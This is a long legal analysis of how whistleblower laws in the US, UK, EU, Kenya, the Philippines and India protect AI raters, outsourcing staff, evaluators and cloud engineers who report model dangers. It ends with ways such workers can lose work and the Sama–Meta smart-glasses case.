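The legislature removed contractors altogether. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes made to satisfy opponents. The trade groups that objected to the word "employee" had proposed a solution that kept contractors in, though other opponents may have wanted them removed. The final law also omits the clause on outside assessors. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*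 notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

The remaining law has two tiers. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement about a model's risks. Only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a listed kind.

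It is unclear exactly who counts as "responsible". LawAI thinks the term could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Either way, it covers only employees. A red-teamer on a six-week contract who finds that a model gives expert help with a biological weapon has no protection, even though this is the kind of risk the law addresses. LawAI sees one possible route to protection, since contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are employees.

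SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so a contractor can report that way, though without protection under the law. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Developers only have to open this channel to covered employees, though raters could use it if a developer let them.

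### New York and Illinois

An earlier version of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, protected both employees and contractors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an amendment removed all the whistleblower protections.

This matters less because New York's general law is broader than California's. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers individual independent contractors who work for a business, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. LawAI points out that significant harm to even one person can be enough, so the painkiller advice seems to qualify.

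Outsiders face a difficulty because the danger must come from an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". The chatbot belongs to the developer, but a New York rater's contract is with the platform. She could argue that the developer is her employer for this purpose because her work furthers its business, but a court might not agree. The engineer at a cloud partner has a simpler argument. If his company sells customers access to a dangerous model, the selling is his own employer's activity.

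Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely modelled on SB 53 and says its whistleblower obligations begin on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that developers may not stop or punish a "covered employee's" disclosure of activities that violate the act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes protections for employees, so the law probably does not protect contractors. Illinois also has a general whistleblower law that, according to LawAI, already protects employees in every industry who report dangers to public health or safety.

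### Federal laws that reach suppliers

Three federal laws on particular subjects reach beyond a company's own staff.

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids public companies and their contractors and subcontractors from retaliating against "an employee" for reporting fraud. For years it was unclear whether this covered the contractors' own employees. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, as is usual in that industry, had no employees. Both said their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns about how the funds were run or described to investors. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the section also protects contractors' employees. Otherwise, it would have protected almost nobody in the mutual fund industry.

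This decision helps employees of outsourcing firms that work for a public company, such as Google's parent, Alphabet. The firm could not lawfully dismiss an employee for telling the authorities that the client had lied to investors about a model's safety tests. The decision does less for a freelancer, who may not be anyone's employee, and does not help someone who reports a danger that involves no fraud.

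The second law, 41 USC 4712, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger isn't illegal. Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, or a manager at their own company who is responsible for investigating, among others. An employee of an outsourcing firm that rates a commercial chatbot would need to show that the firm itself works under a federal contract or subcontract. It isn't enough that the chatbot's developer also sells software to the government. Employees of an evaluator with a federal grant or of a large cloud company would qualify more easily, though a court might want some link between the danger and the federal money. The law excludes work for the intelligence agencies.

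The False Claims Act has the widest wording. Since 2009 it has protected any "employee, contractor, or agent" who suffers retaliation at work for trying to stop fraud against the federal government. A freelance red-teamer could therefore use it if a developer used invented test results to sell a model to a federal agency. The act also allows any "person", including an organisation, to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. However, it covers only fraud against the government, so it would not apply if a chatbot gave users bad medical advice but nobody had deceived the government.

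Congress and the courts have several times extended protection down the supply chain to people who report financial wrongdoing, but only the contracting law does so for people who report dangers.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal whistleblower law written for the AI industry. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 as S.1792, with bipartisan support, and the House version is H.R.3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

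The bill had not become law in July 2026, when Gitau and colleagues proposed amendments and directed supporters to a campaign to write to senators. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would greatly improve protection for contractors whom a developer hires directly. But a freelance rater contracts with a platform. The bill would probably stop the platform from punishing her, but it might not stop the developer from asking the platform to take her off the project.

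She could also have trouble with the phrase about failing to respond properly. Gitau and colleagues object that it makes a whistleblower prove both the danger and the company's poor response, which no comparable law requires. This is particularly difficult for raters, because when someone first reports the painkiller advice, the developer has not yet had a chance to respond.

### Why an evaluator's researcher falls outside the bill

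Gitau and colleagues' discussion of who is covered focuses mostly on independent evaluators. A researcher at one of these organisations might learn that a developer had published only the favourable results, set up a test to understate what the model can do, or misled a regulator about the outcome, and few people are better placed to report it.

Under the bill she is an employee of the evaluation organisation, which may be the developer's contractor or may only have an unpaid partnership with it. She has no contract of employment or services with the developer, so on a plain reading she is not a "covered individual" in relation to the company she wants to report. The bill would protect her if her own organisation dismissed her. But her organisation may well agree with her, and the more likely punishment is that the developer stops giving it models to test.

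The analysis, which AIWI published with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, suggests several changes to the bill. The main change would protect anyone a company has given access to "a non-public AI system or related safety-relevant information" under a written agreement. The bill would also say "person" instead of "individual", as the False Claims Act does, so that organisations could also claim protection. Its ban on retaliation would bind any company that can influence the person's work under a written contract, whether or not it pays them. People for whom a complaint to the Labor Department makes little sense could go straight to federal court.

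This test fits the researcher very well, since she has nearly always signed an access agreement, but it fits the other three people less well. A rater who clicks through a confidentiality agreement has probably made a written agreement, but with the platform. If she scores conversations with a chatbot that is already on sale, the system is public, so she would have to argue that the rating guidelines or the conversations are safety-relevant information. A cloud engineer preparing an unreleased model for launch would have a good case. An engineer who spots a problem in last month's logs would have to rely, like the rater, on the test's vaguer wording about information.

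The amendment could also have covered Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4, if he had signed an agreement. It would not have protected his conversations with friends, because they were neither officials nor people inside OpenAI with authority to act. His approach to a board member would have been easier to defend.

### The cost of wider coverage

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing an earlier AI bill, recognises that protecting more people improves accountability but also has drawbacks. One drawback, according to the trade groups' letter on SB 53, is that each additional protected person could disclose trade secrets and then claim to be a whistleblower. The groups thought that even a law limited to people who handle critical risks would cover a great many people.

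Lawsuits are another cost, which would be highest for microtask platforms because their projects start and stop all the time. If 1% of a platform's 30,000 contractors report a safety concern in a given quarter, that is 300 people, many of whom will lose work within weeks simply because a project ended. Some will sue in good faith. AIWI's proposal to presume retaliation in the first 90 days would make these cases harder for the platform to defend.

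A broad definition can also lead to absurd results. In her *Lawson* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a babysitter suing a parent who worked for a public company and had fired the babysitter for saying the parent's teenage son may have taken part in internet fraud. The majority replied that the Labor Department had applied the broad definition for years without a flood of such cases.

That reply is partly persuasive for AI too, but the best answer to these objections is to limit who can receive a report. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the federal bill would place little burden on companies because it only requires them not to retaliate. The threat to trade secrets comes mainly from publication, and the bill protects only reports made to officials or within companies. Much of the burden would fall on the regulator, which would have to read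 reports from the additional people covered.

Gitau and colleagues weaken this argument somewhat by also asking Congress to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Covering many more people and also letting them go public would have far greater drawbacks than either change alone. If legislators will accept only one, covering more people seems better for raters and evaluators, who often cannot safely use even official channels.

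### "Workers" in Britain

The British rules on protected disclosures cover "workers", a wider group than employees. Under section 230 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker is anyone who has a contract to do work personally for another party, unless that party is a client or customer of the person's own business. Tribunals look at what happens in practice. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers, even though their contracts described them as independent. It did so mainly because Uber set the fares and controlled how the drivers worked. A rater whose platform fixes the pay, supplies the guidelines and monitors the work could make a similar argument.

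Section 43K of the act widens the definition further, for whistleblowing only. Two of its extensions could help raters.

- The first covers people whom a third party introduces or supplies to do work, if the third party, the business they work for, or both largely set the terms. Agency staff are the usual example, but a rater who reaches a developer through a platform might fit.
- The second covers people who work somewhere the business does not control, such as their own homes, even if the contract allows them to send a substitute. A right to send a substitute often prevents someone from being an ordinary worker, and companies sometimes write one into contracts for that reason.

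Section 43K can also make a second organisation responsible. Chris Day, a junior doctor, raised concerns about staffing in a London hospital's intensive care unit. The hospital trust employed him, but he brought a claim against Health Education England, which had arranged his training post. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that being a worker for one organisation did not prevent him from claiming against another under section 43K, and that both could be responsible if each had largely set his terms. An outsourcing firm's employee whose hours, guidelines and targets all come from the developer could use the same reasoning. A researcher who spends months in a developer's offices could perhaps use it too, though her own organisation probably still sets most of her terms.

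These extensions do not cover people who are truly self-employed. A security consultant who negotiates fees with several developers, chooses how to test their models and invoices them through her own company is running a business, and the developers are her customers. If one of them drops her for reporting a danger, she has no whistleblowing claim. The same is generally true of unpaid volunteers. This is odd because experienced red-teamers are more likely than ordinary raters both to work on such terms and to recognise a serious danger.

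### Whom British workers can tell

A worker who goes outside the company is best protected when reporting to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body on an official list. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within the body's remit. In 2025, the list included no AI body. The AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, was not on it, so a rater or evaluator who took a concern there would usually have to meet the stricter tests for wider disclosures.

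Some bodies already on the list can take certain reports about AI. The Information Commissioner takes reports about personal data. The Health and Safety Executive takes reports of dangers to the public from work activities, which might, at a stretch, include a chatbot's medical advice, though its inspectors are unlikely to expect such a report. Members of Parliament are also listed, for any subject that another listed body covers. Ministers could add the AI Security Institute by order, without a new act of parliament. The institute would then need staff to handle disclosures and would probably have to publish yearly figures on them, which developers do not do.

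Other reforms have focused more on what people can report than on who can report it. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects a protected disclosure can cover. Private members' bills, which rarely become law, have repeatedly proposed an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and support people who come forward. The charity Protect has long campaigned to extend protection to self-employed contractors and volunteers. In 2024 the government promised to consult on merging employees and other workers into a single status, but the merger would still leave the genuinely self-employed in a separate group.

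### The four people under each law

The answers below assume that each person works where the law applies, reports a matter the law covers, and reports it to someone the law allows them to tell.

| Law | Freelance rater | Outsourcing firm's employee | Evaluator's researcher | Cloud partner's engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Perhaps, if the ABC test makes her an employee | Yes against his firm; against the developer only if it is a joint employer | Yes against her organisation; no against the developer, which does not employ her | Yes against his own company |
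| California SB 53 and, probably, Illinois SB 315 | No, because she is not the developer's employee | No, because his employer is the supplier | No, because the final California law has no clause for outside assessors | No, because he works for the partner |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Perhaps; contractors count, but the danger must come from her "employer" | Perhaps, with the same difficulty | Doubtful, because the danger comes from the developer | Perhaps, because his company sells the model |
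| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Doubtful; *Lawson* was about contractors' employees | Yes, if the client is a public company | Perhaps, if her organisation is a public developer's contractor | Yes, if his company is public |
| 41 USC 4712 | Doubtful, because she is rarely a federal contractor's employee | Yes, if his firm works under a federal contract or subcontract | Yes, if her organisation has a federal contract or grant | Yes, if his company has a federal contract |
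| False Claims Act | Yes against the platform, as its contractor | Yes against his firm, as its employee | Yes against her organisation; against the developer only if she is its contractor or agent | Yes against his own company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Probably against the platform; doubtful against the developer | Yes against his firm; doubtful against the developer | No against the developer, because she has no contract with it | Yes against his own company; no against the developer |
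| The same bill with the AIWI and CARMA amendment | Perhaps, if she sees a non-public model or safety information | Perhaps, on the same condition | Yes, because she has access under a written agreement | Yes for an unreleased model; less certain for logs |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Probably, as a worker or under section 43K; no if truly self-employed | Yes against his firm; perhaps against a developer that largely set his terms | Yes against her organisation; rarely against the developer | Yes against his own company |

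## Who is protected in the European Union and in the countries where annotation is done

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, whatever their contractual status. This includes people who are truly self-employed, whom British law leaves out. But many of the people who rate models sold in Europe live in Kenya, the Philippines or India, and the directive probably protects very few of them.

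A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so a rater in Dublin would sue under Irish law. Her chances would depend partly on how well Ireland had implemented the directive. By April 2026 all 27 member states had passed implementing laws, but none fully complied with the directive, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026).

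### Whom Article 4 covers

Article 4 sets a minimum list of protected people, including workers, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". The quoted words fit an outsourcing firm's employee, even if a second firm stands between the employer and the developer. A freelance rater who does not count as a worker is covered as self-employed. Protection does not depend on pay, so Nathan Labenz would not have been excluded for testing GPT-4 unpaid. The list also includes former workers and applicants who discover a breach during recruitment.

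The directive also protects some people who report nothing themselves. It covers facilitators, who are people who help the person reporting in a work-related context and whose help should be confidential, such as a colleague who works out which authority to write to. Only individuals can be facilitators, so a charity that supports whistleblowers does not qualify. Colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report are also protected. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add union representatives who have advised the person reporting.

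### The work-related context

A reporter must have learned of the breach through current or past work, in a setting where someone could retaliate against them for reporting it. According to the recitals, these people need special protection because they depend economically on those they report, unlike an ordinary customer with a complaint. The rater who reads the painkiller advice in a task meets this test, but she would not if she got the same advice at home while using the public chatbot.

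The breach can be at any organisation with which the reporter "is or was in contact through his or her work", not only at her own employer. This removes the obstacle that a rater faces under New York law. A researcher at an external evaluator is plainly in contact with the developer whose model she tests. A freelancer who knows the developer only as "the client" has a weaker link, because her only contact is through the tasks on her screen. Under the recitals, states should protect everyone connected "in a broad sense" to the organisation at fault, which favours her, but whether a court would accept so weak a link is untested.

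She must also have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the directive covers. She keeps her protection even if she is wrong about both. She can report suspicions, including about a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will, and her motives don't matter. Rumours and facts that are already fully public do not count. A belief that a model is dangerous is not enough on its own, because the report must concern a breach of EU law.

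### Article 87 and the simplification package

Since 2 August 2026 that rule can be the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 87 applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. Before that date, a report about AI qualified only if it concerned an area on the directive's list, such as product safety or data protection. AIWI argued in 2025 that the AI Act was a product safety law and therefore already covered. The argument now matters mainly to people whom companies punished for earlier reports.

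The EU amended the act just before that date through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 87 or its starting date.

The package temporarily reduced what people can report by postponing other rules. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. A tester who finds that a recruitment tool would fail the high-risk rules has no breach of them to report yet.

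The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, were not postponed. These companies must document their models and publish summaries of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. A rater who does not know which model she is scoring cannot tell which deadline applies, but she needs only reasonable grounds for her belief.

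A single wrong painkiller dose is a poor fit for these duties, so the rater would do better to rely on product safety or consumer law, as she could before August. Article 87 is more useful to people who can see how a developer manages its largest risks. In a guide to the directive for AI workers, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that one of the most advanced models has inadequate cybersecurity. They think it is unclear whether a risk that arises only from a developer's internal use of a model would qualify. That uncertainty could affect the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, who examine such use.

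### Reporting to the company

The directive encourages, but does not require, people to report internally first if the company can fix the problem and they do not fear retaliation. Private companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel and answer within the seven-day and three-month deadlines, which run one after the other.

However, Article 8 requires a company to open this channel only to its own workers. The company "may" also admit freelancers and suppliers' staff. The recitals encourage companies to accept reports from suppliers "to any extent possible" and to explain the procedure to them, for instance on a website, but recitals do not create duties by themselves. EU law may therefore protect a freelance rater who reports to a developer, even though the developer does not have to offer her a channel. If it doesn't offer one, she can go straight to an authority.

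The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly addresses people not knowing the rules. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on models. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, lists signs of a healthy risk culture. One is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making the policy easy to find, for example by publishing it online. Another is not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about the gravest risks from the company's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. It is unclear whether "workers" includes raters paid by a supplier. An annual email to a developer's staff would not reach these raters, but they could read a policy on a public website if they knew which developer's website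 to visit.

### Reporting to an authority

A reporter may go to an authority after reporting internally, at the same time, or instead. The deadlines are similar to those for internal reports, except that the authority can take up to six months to give feedback if it can justify the delay. An authority that cannot deal with the matter must pass it to one that can and tell the reporter. This helps raters, who may not know whether a chatbot's medical advice is a matter for a health regulator, a consumer agency or an AI authority.

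The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office. People who report to an EU body get the same protection as those who report to a national authority. Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, because states had not yet incorporated the AI Act into their whistleblower laws. They wrote before the AI Office had its own reporting channel.

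That channel opened in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose models or of the AI systems that the office supervises. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), AIWI interprets this as including contractors and suppliers. The invitation AIWI commented on covered possible violations of the act and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The painkiller advice fits that description, but making a report that fits it does not automatically give the reporter legal protection.

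Reporters can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. They get a secure inbox through which the office can ask questions without learning who they are. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the reporter within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback on the same timetable as a national authority.

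According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the office needs a reporter's consent before it shares identifying information with anyone else. The office has adopted the directive's standard, under which identifying information includes details from which someone could work out the reporter's identity. A rater's item number is such a detail, so the office should ask her before quoting it to the developer. AIWI advised on the channel's policies and says it could not verify how they work in practice.

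AIWI also warned in 2025 that the office had yet to prove it could enforce the act. The office has since provided some evidence by sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If many raters sent in the thin reports that can reveal a pattern, somebody would have to sort them before the unit could test anything.

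People without a professional connection can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it is a poor substitute because complainants must identify themselves and cannot use it to complain about the general-purpose model duties in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build on another provider's model can complain about those duties through a separate form, which is also not anonymous.

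### Going public

The directive protects public disclosure in three situations.

- The person reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- The person reasonably believes that going to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

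Silence from the company alone is not enough. A rater who waits for the developer's answer before writing to an authority could wait more than six months in total, or more than nine if the authority needs extra time. Writing to both on the same day would cut the wait to about three months, or six if the authority needs extra time.

The danger exception could allow her to go to a newspaper immediately. A chatbot that recommends a toxic dose to anyone who asks is arguably a manifest danger, but a single answer may not prove that it does so regularly. Like any other report, hers must also concern a covered breach. The exception is far more protective than American law.

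### Ireland and Germany

Member states can go further than the directive, and Ireland does so in ways that help raters. Its Protected Disclosures Act counts independent contractors as workers and covers dangers to anyone's health or safety, whether or not they break a law. The painkiller report would therefore qualify without the rater having to identify a breach of consumer law. Ireland's rules are especially important because several American developers have their European headquarters in Dublin.

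The Irish act, however, may leave some evaluators unprotected. It excludes wrongdoing that the worker or the worker's employer is supposed to detect, unless the employer is responsible for it. A freelance red-teamer whom the developer hires directly should fall outside this exclusion, since the developer is in effect her employer. A researcher at an independent evaluator might not, because her organisation exists to find dangers in other companies' models. The problem is similar to the American one with duty speech. A court might well read the exclusion narrowly in light of the directive, but the researcher cannot be sure of that before she reports.

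Germany stays closer to the directive's minimum. Companies must open their internal channels to their own staff and to temporary agency workers assigned to them, but can exclude the employees of other suppliers. An outsourcing firm that rates answers as a service usually does not lend its staff to the developer as a temporary agency would, so the developer's channel could be closed to the firm's raters. German law also does not require companies or authorities to offer anonymous reporting. It protects reports on listed subjects, including crimes and breaches of various safety rules, so someone reporting only a breach of the AI Act would need to check whether the list covers it.

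Koivula and Koch describe where people can report in each country. Ireland has a Protected Disclosures Commissioner, but when they wrote in 2025 the country had not named a body to receive disclosures about AI. In Germany, the Federal Office of Justice runs a general reporting office that also advises people before they report.

Concern about narrow subject lists extends beyond AI. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, visited five countries for its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* and found that many people thought the scope of protection was too narrow, particularly on workplace issues.

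### Whistleblower law in Kenya, the Philippines and India

None of these countries had a working general whistleblower law for private companies by 2025. Each protects some people in narrower circumstances.

| Country | General law | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | None; parliament had considered several bills | The Bribery Act protects people who report bribery. The Employment Act makes it unfair to dismiss an employee for bringing a complaint against the employer. |
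| Philippines | None; members of Congress had repeatedly introduced bills | A witness protection law covers people who testify about serious crimes. The Labor Code bans retaliation over complaints about wages. |
| India | The Whistle Blowers Protection Act, passed in 2014 but not in force, and limited to wrongdoing involving public servants | Listed companies and some others must let directors and employees report "genuine concerns" and must guard them against victimisation. |

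A freelance rater has almost no protection under these laws, because most of them protect employees or concern corruption. The Indian rule for companies is the most useful of them. It covers genuine concerns, which need not involve a crime, so an employee of a listed outsourcing firm in India could report the painkiller advice to his firm, though the rule does not oblige the firm to pass the warning to its client.

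Some workers may be able to sue the client in their own country. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal held that former Facebook moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although an outsourcing firm had employed them. The court did not decide whether Meta had wronged them, and their cases were not about reporting a dangerous AI model. But the ruling makes it harder for a foreign client to argue that Kenyan courts lack jurisdiction over claims by its supplier's workers.

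### Whether the directive reaches a rater outside the EU

The AI Act applies to a developer that sells a model in Europe, wherever the developer is based. No similar rule clearly extends the directive to people outside the EU who helped train that model. The recitals say that protection should not depend on EU citizenship, but this settles the question only for non-citizens working in the EU, such as a Kenyan in Berlin.

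Koivula and Koch think protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship. On their reading, someone who lives in the EU is covered even under a foreign contract, and someone who lives elsewhere is covered if they have an EU employment contract. AIWI takes a similar view and says people outside the EU can use the AI Office's tool but do not get EU protection against retaliation. Koch founded AIWI, so the two views are not independent.

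A rater in Nairobi could argue that Article 4 protects him, because it covers people who work under a supplier's direction and does not say where the supplier must be. If the supplier's client is a developer based in France, the rater could try suing the developer in a French court. The court would have to accept the case, decide which country's law applied, and find that the developer, not only the Kenyan supplier, had punished him. If the developer is American and the rater's contract is with a Kenyan firm, he has little reason to expect an EU court to help. Neither version of this argument appears to have been tested.

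His position would be strongest if he had signed directly with a company in an EU country, under that country's law. A platform can avoid this by contracting through a subsidiary elsewhere. The EU's supply-chain due diligence directive provides for workers like him through complaints procedures rather than protection at work.

In practice, most raters outside the EU must therefore rely on anonymity for protection. A rater in Kenya, the Philippines or India can write to the AI Office in English, leave out her name and answer questions through the inbox. If the platform identifies her anyway and stops sending her work, the AI Office can still investigate the developer, but it cannot get her the work back.

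### How location changes the position of the four people

If the freelance rater lives in Lisbon, she has a good claim to protection. She is self-employed, she saw the painkiller advice at work, and on Koivula and Koch's reading her American contract does not matter. She still has to connect the advice to an area of EU law. If she lives in Manila and has the same contract, she can send the same report to the same office, but her only protection is anonymity.

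The outsourcing firm's employee is best protected if he works in Dublin. Irish law covers the danger to health and lets him report to the developer if the problem is mainly the developer's responsibility. In Nairobi, he might challenge his dismissal as unfair, but Kenya's Employment Act refers to complaints against his employer, and his complaint is about the client.

The directive can protect the evaluator's researcher, whom the American bill leaves out. If she works in Paris, she can report a developer that has never employed her, and some of the protection extends to her organisation. But many evaluators are in Britain or the United States. A researcher in London can use the AI Office's tool, but the office is not a prescribed person in Britain, so the stricter British tests would apply.

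A cloud partner's engineer in Frankfurt is an ordinary worker with access to his own company's channel, and he can report what he sees in the developer's logs because his work brings him into contact with the developer. In Bengaluru, his position depends on whether his employer is a listed company, which he may never have checked. A listed Indian company must give him a way to report genuine concerns, but an unlisted subsidiary of an American cloud company may not have to.

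## How people who are not employees are punished for reporting

A company that dismisses an employee usually leaves evidence, such as a letter with a date and a reason, but it can stop giving work to someone who is not an employee without leaving any. A freelance rater who reports a dangerous answer on Monday and finds her task queue empty on Thursday may never learn whether the two are connected, and under most laws she has to show that they are.

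### Five ways to lose the work

A client can punish reporting by ending its contract with the supplier or letting it expire. Clients so often do this for other reasons that a sudden ending is weak evidence of retaliation. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes Mercor abruptly closing a Meta project called Musen, which had employed some 5,000 labellers at its peak. One contractor said managers had kept saying that the client was very happy and that the project would run until the end of the year. Nothing in that account suggests retaliation, but a labeller who had complained about Meta the week before would have suspected it and had no way to check. The same doubt arises when a contract expires soon after a supplier's staff vote for a union.

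A platform can punish a rater for reporting by withholding tasks or closing her account. Software assigns the tasks, and a rater cannot see how many others receive. To show that she lost work because of a report, she would have to compare herself with raters who had similar skills and scores but reported nothing, and only the platform has that data. A closed account is easier to prove, but the platform can usually cite a rule to justify it. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), automated detection on Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

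Blacklisting is even harder to detect. Some contracts let a customer bar particular people from its projects, and a developer could give the same name to every supplier it uses. The rater would see a few unexplained rejections, which freelancers get anyway. British construction firms shared a blacklist for years before anyone could prove it. In 2009, the Information Commissioner's staff raided the Consulting Association and seized files on more than 3,000 workers, some of whom had raised safety concerns.

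A developer can also leave a tester out of the next round. Nathan Labenz got a phone call when OpenAI removed him from its red team, but a tester who isn't invited back gets no call. That tester also had no right to an invitation, and the group of testers is so small and varied that comparing its members would show very little about why one was left out.

Finally, a developer can revoke a researcher's access to its model. The researcher can easily prove that this happened, but it is harder to prove that it was retaliation. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers do, so a developer that wants to punish a critic can enforce a rule that the critic broke.

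### Sama and Meta's smart glasses

The best-documented recent case concerns annotators at Sama, the outsourcing firm that had earlier dismissed Daniel Motaung in Nairobi. They labelled video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train Meta's AI to interpret what the glasses record. In February 2026 some of them described the work to the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, which published the story late that month.

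The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that the annotators had seen people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes one annotator who doubted that the people filmed knew about it, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording". In one clip, glasses that a man had left on a bedside table recorded his wife changing her clothes.

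This was a privacy problem rather than a dangerous model, but the annotators were in a similar position to the rater with the painkiller advice. They recognised what was wrong from the task itself. The Next Web reports that they had no way to flag footage they thought someone had recorded without consent, and that they could have lost their jobs for refusing the work. Sama's contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements. Meta responded that contractors sometimes review what users share with its AI, as its privacy policy says, and that it filters the data first.

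On 16 April Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 employees, with six days' notice, because Meta had ended a major contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) says Sama had tried and failed to keep the work.

There are three explanations for Meta's decision.

- Meta told the BBC that it ended the partnership because Sama "don't meet our standards". It declined to specify which standards or when it had assessed them. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure.
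- Naftali Wambalo, co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against the workers for speaking out, and that the only standards involved were "standards of secrecy". Meta has not directly addressed this, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026).
- The Kenyan site HapaKenya suggested that Meta may have wanted to distance itself from the place where the alleged breaches happened, since regulators had begun to investigate.

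The timing is consistent with all three. If a client learns from a newspaper that its supplier's staff are talking about customers' bedrooms, it might sincerely call that a failure of standards, but it would still be ending the contract because the staff talked.

The story led to official inquiries and a lawsuit. Britain's Information Commissioner wrote to Meta in early March asking how it handles the footage. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative. Neither office appears to have published a finding. South Africa's regulator met Meta in September and says no single law governs such devices (van Rooyen, *Meta met Information Regulator over its camera glasses*, 2026). In the United States, two plaintiffs filed a class action on 4 March over Meta's claim that the glasses were "designed for privacy". An amended complaint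 dated 31 August also covers bystanders (The News International, *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them*, 2026), though courts have been wary of privacy claims from people who never used the product.

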